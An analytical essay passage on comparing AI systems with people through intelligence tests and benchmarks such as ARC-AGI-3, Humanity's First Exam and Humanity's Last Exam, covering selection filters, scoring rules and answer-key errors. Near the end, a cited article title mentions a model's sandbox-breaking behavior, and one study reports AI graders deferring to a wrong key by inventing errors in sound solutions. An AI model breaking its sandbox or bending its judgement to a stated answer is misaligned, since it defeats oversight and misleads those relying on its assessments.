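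The tests also stop at the upper limit of human ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which introduced the ARC puzzles, Chollet (2019) observes that intelligence tests "by construction" contain only tasks that humans can perform, since including others would be pointless. He compares g, the general factor of intelligence, with physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, swimming and sit-ups, the results would probably all correlate, and we could extract a general factor of fitness, but it would not show that the human body is suited to every environment, including the surface of Venus.

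Chollet argues that human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are very good at navigation puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do them in four. They can find a nearly shortest route through a few points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always choosing the farthest point.

*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists tasks that narrow AI systems could already do but unaided people could not, such as working out a password from the sound of typing or telling from a retinal photograph whether someone smokes. Such items would be useless in a human intelligence test because everyone would be guessing.

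Chollet still thinks AI tests should use human abilities as their reference. He believes that any measure of intelligence needs a definite range of tasks, and that the tasks that matter to humans are the only range researchers can study meaningfully at present. This is a good reason to state the range a test covers, but the test still measures intelligence only within that range.

### Moravec's paradox

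AI researchers discovered how demanding some abilities that people share are when they connected computers to cameras and mechanical arms. Early programs had played games, proved theorems and solved calculus problems. Moravec (1984) recalled in *Robots That Rove* that larger programs on more powerful computers could "sometimes, with luck" find and grab a bright block on a dark table. The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot, computed for about 15 minutes before each metre of travel and took about five hours to cross a large room.

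Machines do well at what people find hard and badly at what people find easy, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) gave the example of two chess computers that ranked among the world's top 100 players as long as someone typed in the moves. Robots that could find and move the pieces were complex and unreliable. He estimated that average computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them at narrow reasoning, and a million times worse at perception and movement. These were rough guesses, based partly on the computation needed to imitate a retina.

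Moravec attributed the difficulty to evolution. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to organise the brain for seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He said the difficulty surprised people because they hadn't appreciated the skill of perception, since every human being and most animals share it.

Test designers choose items on which people's results vary. This helps explain why people were surprised that seeing and walking are hard for machines, but not why they are hard. Designers had no reason to test seeing and walking, so no test score showed how much those abilities involve, whereas chess separates people well and looked like a high point of thought. But an ability that everyone has is not necessarily hard for machines, since even a basic calculator can add 2 and 3, as nearly every adult can.

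Moravec's paradox may not hold as a general rule. Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that AI researchers who endorse it consider only the problems they find interesting. Endless tasks are easy for both people and machines. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* gives single-digit arithmetic and drawing simple shapes as examples.

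Leaving out tasks that are easy for both people and machines can create the appearance of Moravec's paradox where none exists. Imagine 100 tasks, with 25 easy for both, 25 hard for both, 25 easy only for people and 25 easy only for machines. Half of the tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and so are half of those that are hard for people. Now remove the 25 that are easy for both. Every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, compared with only half of those that are hard for people. Moravec's observations about the robots of his time still stand, but they don't establish that a task is more likely to be hard for machines if it is easy for people.

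### The argument, step by step

The case against using human intelligence tests to compare machines with people has four premises:

1. Designers keep an item in an intelligence test only if some of the intended test-takers pass it and others fail.
2. The test therefore has few items on abilities that nearly all of these people share, and none on tasks that no person can do.
3. A machine can lack an ability that nearly all people share, or have one that no person has.
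4. A test reveals a difference in an ability only if it has items on that ability.

It follows that a test built on differences between people need not measure what separates a machine from a person.

Premise 1 is true relative to the people a test is meant for, so tests for a wide range of ages include more of the abilities that adults share. But even the youngest children who took Binet's test could already see, move around and understand speech.

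Premise 2 is about test items, but shared abilities also enter a test as requirements for taking it. To solve a picture puzzle, someone must see the picture and understand the instructions. A machine that couldn't see would fail, and its score would look the same as that of a machine that couldn't reason. Testers often remove such requirements, as they did when they typed in moves for chess computers. Chollet notes that intelligence tests assume a good deal of prior knowledge without listing it. That assumption is usually safe with people, who mostly have the knowledge, but not with machines.

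A small computer program from 2003 supports premise 3. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and it scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. Dowe, who had worked on it, and Hernández-Orallo report that it checked number sequences for a few standard patterns, so it could continue 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, and looked up words to find missing prefixes and suffixes. For question types it couldn't handle, it received the score expected from guessing. The program, part of an undergraduate project, could do almost nothing else that an average adult can. Modern systems have far more of the shared abilities, so researchers have to check case by case whether a particular one is missing.

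### Does the choice of test matter?

Premise 4 is the most doubtful, because a test can give evidence about abilities it doesn't directly examine. Among people, a vocabulary score helps predict skill at puzzles. In 1927 Spearman generalized from such links to the "indifference of the indicator", the principle that any test can measure intelligence if it correlates with g. On this view, it doesn't matter that intelligence tests have no items on walking or seeing.

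The psychologist Douglas Detterman applied the same idea to AI after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In *A challenge to Watson* (Detterman, 2011), he offered to assemble a new set of intelligence tests that would give a computer an IQ score. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes the challenge's two levels. Programmers could see the types of test beforehand only at the easier level.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that a varied set of unfamiliar tests would have exposed the 960-line program, but they predicted that testers would end up choosing whatever current machines were bad at. Such a test would resemble a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from programs, and testers would have to replace it whenever machines improved.

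Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's deeper objection is that a correlation can only be measured within a population. A test's correlation with g among people describes how people differ, and it need not hold for machines. Continuing a series correlates strongly with g in people, yet their small program did it well. Reading distorted letters presumably has almost no correlation with g, yet the machines of the time failed at it. Programmers could even build a machine that fails easy items and passes hard ones. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo saw no natural population of machines in which to measure correlations, and doubted that machines had a g.

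Researchers have since found something like g in language models. The essayist Curmudgeon's Corner reports a study in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Models that did better on one test tended to do better on the others, and the results fitted a general factor. Differences in the amount and quality of training data might be enough to produce this factor.

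This result answers the objection about populations, at least for language models, but it doesn't justify applying the indifference of the indicator to comparisons between machines and people. The models' general factor also depends only on differences within the group, so an ability that all 591 models had, or all lacked, couldn't contribute to it. Premise 4 does need correcting, because a test can reveal a difference in an ability if it has items on that ability or on something that varies with it among the test-takers being compared. The argument still works with that change, because correlations found among people, or among language models, need not hold between the two groups.

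### How wide is the human range?

If human scores are used as reference points on a longer scale of ability, it matters how much of that scale people cover. IQ doesn't measure this, because its standard deviation is defined as 15. If all differences in ability shrank to a tenth of their size, everyone's IQ would stay the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that people cover very little of the range of possible intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), he draws the everyday scale of intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein, then draws a longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The usual argument for this picture is that human brains differ very little from one another compared with how much they differ from the brains of other animals or from other possible minds. But the lines have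 no units, so they illustrate the claim without measuring anything.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is substantial compared with the range of intelligence below human level. William Shockley's 1957 study found that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Chess programs took about 40 years to rise from an amateur rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range.

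The output ratios and contest scores don't translate directly into ability. If a discovery takes five skills in succession, a scientist who is 60% better at each will be about ten times as productive, since 1.6⁵ is 10.5. Because of a floor effect, the Putnam scores don't measure how far the lowest third were from solving a problem.

Programs spent decades crossing the human range, but that time depends on the speed of progress as well as the width of the range. AI Impacts' examples are mostly board games and end in the early 2010s. On GPQA's science questions, OpenAI's models went from just above the score of skilled outsiders to above that of recruited specialists in less than two years. The range may have been narrower there, or progress may have been faster, and we can't tell which from the crossing time alone.

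AI Impacts warns against inferring much from human variation. Every generation has new harmful mutations, which would produce differences in ability even if improving on the best human brains were extremely hard. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design. For the same reason, the similarity of human brains is weak evidence that the range is narrow. Runners' bodies also have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest can run a mile in about a quarter of the time mediocre runners need.

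An online debate about Yudkowsky's picture ran into similar problems. One side argued that a typical person is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world, and couldn't have invented general relativity. The other side replied that such feats are by definition at the top of the human range, so a typical person would fail at them however narrow the range was. Others thought that training explains most of the gap, since the typical person couldn't read a thousand years ago.

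One experiment compared how quickly different species learned to pick the odd object out of a group. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The difference between the children and the best humans (622 trials) is slightly smaller than the difference between the monkeys and the children (710). As a ratio, however, the human range is much larger, because the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans, while the monkeys needed 1.9 times as many as the children. The slowest humans tested were young children, so the comparison overstates the range among adults.

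The wider the range of human ability, the further testers can safely extend a scale based on people. Suppose the weakest and strongest adults are 10 units apart on some longer scale, and testers can place each of them to within about 1 unit. The estimated size of a unit will be off by about 14%. For a system 100 units above the strongest adult, that is an error of about 14 units, more than the entire human range. If adults span 300 units instead, the same placement errors put the unit off by about 0.5%, and the error for that system is only about half a unit.

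If Yudkowsky is right, human reference points can mark only a short stretch of the scale. Testers would need other reference points, such as animals and infants below the adult range and tasks of known difficulty above it. If AI Impacts is right, beginners, typical adults and experts could mark much of the distance from the simplest minds to the best human mind. AI Impacts makes no claim about how far ability can extend beyond the best human, so even a wide human range could be a small part of the whole scale.

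## Tasks that almost every person can do

Some AI benchmarks consist of tasks that intelligence tests leave out because nearly everyone would pass them. Such tasks can show that a machine lacks something people take for granted. Two prominent examples are Humanity's First Exam, a set of elementary questions that Google released in November 2026, and the ARC-AGI series, whose newest version consists of small games without instructions.

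### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find trivial. Its name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word. Models from several companies get these wrong.

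The researchers started from widely shared social-media posts of new models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into a trial set of 500 prompts and sorted the skills involved into 23 narrow abilities. Then they wrote new questions, each testing a single ability so that the cause of a failure would be clear. The finished benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts, each family based on one of these "seed" questions.

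Reviewers checked each seed in three ways. The task had to be easy to explain, a person had to be able to solve it with common sense or perception alone, and a leading model's failure had to look absurd. These checks relied on judgements about people rather than measurements. The selection rules set no minimum success rate among human test-takers, and the paper says only that a majority of humans can complete the tasks, which is a much weaker claim than that nearly everyone can.

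Between May and June 2026, the researchers also gave each candidate seed four times to each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and dropped it if all 20 answers were right. A question that each model answers correctly 97% of the time still has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer and being kept. The benchmark therefore probably contains many questions that models rarely miss, along with some that they miss regularly.

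Because the questions were chosen for having made models fail, a model that gets 97% on them would probably do better on easy questions in general. The benchmark can therefore show that models fail some easy questions, but not how often they do so in everyday use.

### Scoring by repeated success

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly, which leaves little room to rank them. Kelly and colleagues therefore also used a stricter rule that gives a model credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers every prompt correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers. The top five averaged 85.8% under this rule and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four tries was enough, the same five models scored 100%.

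The drop from about 97% to 85.8% is smaller than we would expect if mistakes were random. A model with a 97% chance of success on each attempt, independent of the others, would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). Even at 98% per attempt, it would do so only 72% of the time, and all five models did better than that.

Their errors must therefore cluster in a small share of the families. At 97%, a model gives about 65 wrong answers in the 2,176 attempts that the strict rule covers. If these were scattered at random, about 52 of the 136 families would contain at least one. A strict score of 85.8% means that only about 19 did.

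Clustering also explains why the strict score adds information to the accuracy figure. Suppose two models each give 65 wrong answers. One has all its errors in five families and scores 96% under the strict rule. The other has errors in 52 families and scores about 62%. A user could learn which tasks to avoid with the first model, whereas the second might fail on almost any kind of task.

The strict rule also restores some separation between the leading models. Their single-try scores span about two percentage points, while their strict scores span 12. Sampling error also grows, because the strict scores are based on 136 families instead of 544 prompts. If we treat prompts as independent for the single-try scores and families as independent for the strict scores, the gap between the highest and lowest of these models is about two standard errors on a single try and about three under the strict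 rule.

Much of that improvement comes from asking more often. On the item curve with a = 1, a system passes an item four units below its ability 98.2% of the time, and one answer provides 0.018 units of information. If the system must succeed 16 times in a row, its chance falls to 75%, and the single pass-or-fail result provides about 0.25 units, as much as one well-matched item. Counting the right answers among the 16 attempts would provide 0.28, so all-or-nothing scoring loses a little information when errors are independent. It is worth using because errors aren't independent, or because the user needs an unbroken run of successes.

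Scores also depend on the chosen number of attempts. With 160 independent attempts per family instead of 16, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass fewer than 1% of the families, turning the ceiling effect into a floor effect. Weaker models are already closer to that floor. Across the 18 models, the strict family score was between 7.6 and 80.1 percentage points lower than the lenient one.

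People would lose marks under this rule as well. Someone who randomly got one answer in a hundred wrong would have a strict score of 85%, almost the same as the top models' average of 85.8%. Comparing that average with an assumed human score of 100% would therefore be a mistake. A fair comparison would need people to answer under the same rule, which is hard to arrange because a person who sees the same question four times will remember it.

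### What a failure shows, and what a pass shows

In Humanity's First Exam, the leading models succeeded in every family of tasks when they had several chances. This suggests that when they fail tasks people find trivial, it is mostly because they use their abilities unreliably, not because they lack them. For many purposes unreliability is just as bad, since a company that wants to automate a job without supervision needs the right answer on the first attempt.

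Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but how bad that is depends on how much of the test is visual. The error rate on perception prompts would be 2.7 times the rate on the rest if they made up half the test, and equal to it if they made up 73%. Extra reasoning time helped much less on visual prompts than on text and symbols, which is a better clue to the cause. A model that has misread the colour of a letter can't fix the mistake by thinking longer about the list. Moravec's paradox would also lead us to expect trouble with vision.

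Failures of this kind are weak evidence about the model's other abilities. In people, miscounting mugs in a picture would be a sign of some general problem, because almost anyone who can do advanced mathematics can also count mugs. It would be a serious mistake to infer from the same error that an AI system is unintelligent. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for more than a century.

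Alan Turing made a related point in 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", in response to an argument from mathematical logic that for any given machine there is some question it can't answer correctly. He wrote that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased when a machine does. He added that a person who can answer the question has won only a "petty triumph" over that one machine, and another machine might answer it correctly.

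Turing's remark applies to the way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions, since one wrong answer from one of five models was enough for a question to qualify. A question that only one model fails shows a weakness of that model, not a limit of AI. The mugs and the neon sign are better evidence because several companies' models fail them, though the next generation may not. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports fast progress over six months and asks the public for more questions that models still get wrong.

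A pass shows less than a failure about how systems compare, but it can help certify a minimum success rate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 16 times out of 16. With 95% confidence, its success rate on that question is at least 83%, which still allows for one failure in six. Showing with the same confidence that it succeeds at least 99.9% of the time would take about 3,000 attempts without a mistake. The strongest practical argument for testing easy tasks at length may be that people assume systems are reliable on them and don't check.

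### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI series is also designed around tasks that people can do and machines can't, but its tasks are harder for people. The volunteers' score of 66% on ARC-AGI-2 indicates that the puzzles are within reach of ordinary people without special knowledge, but not so simple that almost everyone finds them easy.

Machines have now caught up on the first two versions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, lists GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and three versions of Gemini 4 in its *Results* table, all at 98.5% on the original puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8%. The foundation also runs a contest for systems that work offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

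ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, came out in March 2026 and replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning.

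The foundation tested ten first-time players on each game. People solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported at the launch in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. These percentages measure how efficiently a system completes levels, not the share of games it solves. For each level, the scorer divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the AI needed and squares the result, so a system that finishes a level with ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for it. Later levels count for more, and no level can earn more than 100%.

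The human baseline is set by the second-best of the ten players, so a score of 100% is well above what a typical person would get. Someone who finishes every level but needs one and a half times as many actions as the baseline scores 44%, and someone who finishes with twice as many scores 25%. The headline contrast at launch, 100% for humans and under 1% for machines, was therefore partly a result of the formula, although a human score of 25% or 44% would also have been far ahead of any model.

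That lead disappeared within six months. The table gives scores for some of the leading models. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the other set-up also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next.

| When reported | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
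| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The set-up even changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads when the software preserves the models' reasoning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% relied on OpenAI's own software. François Chollet, who created the series, is more permissive. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them along with the cost.

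Chollet seems right to distinguish between letting a machine keep its reasoning from move to move and giving it software tailored to the games. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, so a machine that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions closer to theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had hand-crafted tailored software, but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

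Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened on the screen, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this method and 13% without it. The model's apparent inability to play these games in July was therefore partly due to the software around it.

### General intelligence as the absence of a gap

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's benchmarks measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. The gap closes, and AGI arrives, when no one can write a task that people can do and AI can't.

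This definition is useful because it doesn't require a theory of intelligence, and because a single good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that AGI has arrived. It also directs attention to abilities that exams miss. ARC Prize (2025) credits the original puzzles with pinpointing the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when models were already scoring near the maximum on many other tests.

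The definition makes AGI easy to rule out but very hard to confirm. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI. Scores had risen rapidly by September, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to GPT-6 Astra. The foundation replied that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed games with fixed rules leave out the open-ended complexity of the world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and thought the key question was how robust the new ability is.

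The foundation's position is consistent, though it can look like moving the goalposts. "No such tasks are left" is a claim about all possible tasks, and passing one benchmark removes only one set of counterexamples. A long, well-funded search that repeatedly fails to find such tasks could support the claim. Google's public call for questions and each new version of ARC-AGI are attempts to find them.

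### Choosing tasks because machines fail them

If benchmark designers keep only the tasks that current machines fail, people will far outscore machines when the benchmark appears, however small the gap is across all the tasks that people can do. Suppose everyone can do a set of 1,000 tasks, and the best model can do 980 of them. On a benchmark made of the other 20, people would score 100% and the model 0%. If the next model can do 990, including ten of those 20, it will score 50%, although its success rate on the whole set is only one percentage point higher.

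Dowe and Hernández-Orallo predicted this kind of selection in 2012. Humanity's First Exam openly applies such a filter. The ARC Prize Foundation calibrates difficulty on people, but it also releases new versions as models master the old ones, which has much the same effect on models' starting scores.

Choosing tasks that models fail is a sound way to show that a gap between people and machines exists. One task that people can do and a machine can't is enough, however many others the designer discarded. But it is a mistake to treat the score on those tasks as the size of the gap, or its rise as the speed of progress. The share of newly written easy tasks that models fail, before any filtering, would be a more useful measure. If that share keeps falling, the gap is closing, even if models start near zero on each new benchmark.

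The definition also doesn't measure how far a system exceeds people, because it counts tasks that people can do and machines can't, but ignores the reverse. A system that matched people at everything and one that was a thousand times better would both have a residual gap of zero. A system that surpassed every mathematician but couldn't count the mugs would still fall short of AGI. AGI can reasonably be defined this way, but the definition can't serve as a scale of capability.

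ARC-AGI-3 has this limit in its scoring. GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, on average, and beat the median player on 96% of levels. It got no extra credit for the margin, because a level's score is capped at the human baseline. A later model that needed half as many actions as Astra would gain at most 0.1 percentage points. The foundation could easily remove the cap. Because the score squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the system's, a system that needed half the baseline's actions would then score 400% on the level. This change would separate the leading models again, at least until they approached the minimum number of actions needed to finish each game.

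The definition's reference to "any skill a human can" acquire is also ambiguous. It could mean the skills of all people taken together, or those a typical person could acquire. No individual could become an expert in every field in which some human is an expert, so under the first reading a system would have to be far more capable than any person to count as generally intelligent. The second reading sets a much lower standard, which GPT-6 Astra has met on these games. Tasks that ordinary volunteers can solve in a single session test only that lower standard.

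The foundation's next version may move away from such tasks. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Many people cannot invent something on request. The designers will therefore have to find inventions that are easy for people, or drop the old requirement that untrained people can solve every task, in which case the series will test what only some people can do.

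## Tasks that almost no one, or no one, can do

Some questions are so specialised that only a few people in the world can answer them. No one person could answer a large collection of such questions, even if a specialist could answer each one. Other problems remain unsolved despite people's attempts. Test designers have turned to all of these as AI systems mastered easier material. Graders can mark responses to specialist questions against an existing answer, though that answer may be wrong, but they have no answer to use for unsolved problems.

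### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. One is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes how nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

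Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 qualifying questions, and reviewers with graduate degrees helped choose the final 2,500.

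The average subject has fewer than 25 questions, so someone who answered every question in one subject and none elsewhere would score about 1%. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options each, so blind guessing could add almost five points. A typical specialist would therefore score about 6% at best. A mathematician with wide interests could do better, because 41% of the questions are mathematical.

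The organisers took the models' low scores as a sign of a marked gap between AI and the "expert human frontier", which is the pooled knowledge of about 1,000 people. o1's score of 8.0% was probably already higher than most of the individuals who wrote the exam would have got.

### Why the first scores were near zero

When the exam came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Such low scores were almost inevitable because the designers had dropped draft questions that models answered correctly. Suppose a model always gets 600 of 1,000 draft questions right, never gets 300 right, and gets the other 100 right half the time. It would score about 65% on the drafts. If the designers drop every question it gets right on one try, the 300 it never gets right and about 50 of the last 100 remain. On a second try, it would get about 25 of those 350 right, so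 its score would fall to about 7% even though its ability hasn't changed.

The real filter was about as severe. Models did well enough to disqualify the question in roughly 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts (81%), even though the question writers were trying to stump them and could win money for it. The organisers attribute the scores above zero largely to inconsistency, as with the 25 questions in the example, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

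The filter probably lowered the scores of other models too. DeepSeek R1 was not used to choose the questions, yet it scored only 8.5% on those without images. Models of the same generation tend to fail similar questions, so removing the questions that some of them can answer also removes many that the others could.

Floor effects also made the early rankings uncertain. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) ranks each model by how many others are clearly better, meaning that their margins of error lie entirely above its own. The four models that scored from 7.2% to 9.2% shared second place because only one model was clearly better than any of them.

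Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the top score in January 2026, at 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Google reported 48.4% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February. On Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with 61.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%. No one could have predicted from the earlier near-zero scores how long models would take to reach this level.

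Part of the rise may be because the questions are public, so developers of later models could see them. The organisers keep a private set of questions to check for this.

### Errors in the answer key

The filter that removed questions models could answer also tended to keep questions with wrong answer keys. If a contributor's own answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to have failed, and the question passes the filter. If 3% of the 70,000 drafts had wrong answers and all of these passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that remained, or 16%. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, likewise traces the exam's errors to how the organisers chose questions.

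Human reviewers were supposed to catch such mistakes, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full. They spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

Several groups have since estimated the error rate. The organisers had students from leading American universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full, then discussed the disputed ones with the people who wrote them. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. FutureHouse used one of its AI research agents and outside specialists to check 321 chemistry and biology questions. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

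The organisers' figure for biology, chemistry and health is about 18%, but it rises to 25% if one expert's objection is enough to count against a question. Much of the dispute with FutureHouse is therefore about how many experts have to object. Requiring several is reasonable for questions this specialised, because one reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that settles the answer.

The physics questions have similar problems. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 of them and found 16 with incorrect or unphysical answers. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the expected answer to a question about metal fatigue assumes a maximum of 10 million load cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it is marked wrong.

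The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole exam. It passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions corrected only the accompanying explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so these numbers make the exam look worse than it is.

Their test results allow a better estimate of the share of questions revised. With the corrections, GPT-5.2's score rose by 9.95 points on all the text questions and by 38.04 points on those with a revised problem or answer. If the whole gain came from the revised questions, they make up about 26% of the text questions (9.95 ÷ 38.04). The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%. But the team used AI models to help find and check its corrections, which may have biased the new key towards answers that models tend to give.

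Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a system can earn through ability alone. If 15.4% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would score 84.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4% would correspond to about 73% of the questions with correct keys. If 26% are wrong, the ceiling is 74% and the same score corresponds to about 83%. This uncertainty is several times larger than the gap between the two leading models. A score well above the ceiling would suggest that a model had memorised the key, including its mistakes.

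Questions that every model fails don't help to rank the models, but they are a good place to look for such mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on several statistics exams and rechecked each multiple-choice question that no model, or only one, had answered correctly. It found two wrong answer keys among 25 questions on a high-school exam.

### When the system knows better than the key

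Careful reviewers can remove some errors from an answer key, but not those that no person recognises. Suppose an expert writes a key that is 90% correct. A system that is right 98% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of the expert's, will score about 88%. A perfect system will score 90%, while one that copies all the expert's mistakes will score 100%. Once a system is better than the expert, further gains in its score come mostly from matching the expert's errors.

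A wrong answer key can also lead an AI grader to misjudge the reasoning behind an answer. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models 50 sound solutions, each with a wrong answer that they described as known to be correct. The share of solutions in which the models reported an error rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model placed the error at a particular step in the middle of the sound reasoning.

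This limit disappears where someone can check an answer without already knowing it. Mathematics has the most powerful way to do this, which is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, and specialists confirmed it the day after its release.

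Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes how the specialists compiled all 175,187 files, made sure that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions, and used several independently written checking programs. They also had to confirm that the statement in Lean really was the Riemann hypothesis. People still have to check the statement themselves, but this is far less work than reading the proof.

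In software, testers can run the program. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks, each with its own automatic tests, and EnterpriseOps-Gym grades an AI agent by the state of a company's databases after the agent finishes. A solution better than the test author's own will normally pass. But people still write the tests, and they can leave out a requirement or add an unnecessary one.

Security research shows the difference between scoring against an answer key and measuring an outcome. In one benchmark, Anthropic tests whether its models can find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that people have already published. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Finding an unpublished flaw can't raise this score, however serious the flaw is. Testers can instead count new flaws that they have confirmed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug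 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports one security firm's finding that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

The number of new bugs a model can find isn't limited by what humans already know, but it depends on the software as well as the model. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that each round of searching had left fewer and subtler bugs for the next. A later model could therefore be better and still find fewer bugs. Direct competition between systems requires neither an answer key nor a supply of undiscovered bugs, which is why chess engines can keep improving long after humans stopped being able to judge their moves.

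Much expert work has no such check. Artificial Analysis lists a medical benchmark that grades answers against criteria written by physicians, and a legal one in which three judges grade each document criterion by criterion. If advice is better than the physicians' own in ways their criteria don't cover, it earns no extra credit. Other benchmarks ask judges to choose between two anonymous pieces of work. This requires no answer key, but the judges must still be able to tell which piece is better. When they can't easily find fault with either of two legal arguments, they may choose the more persuasive one instead of the sounder one.

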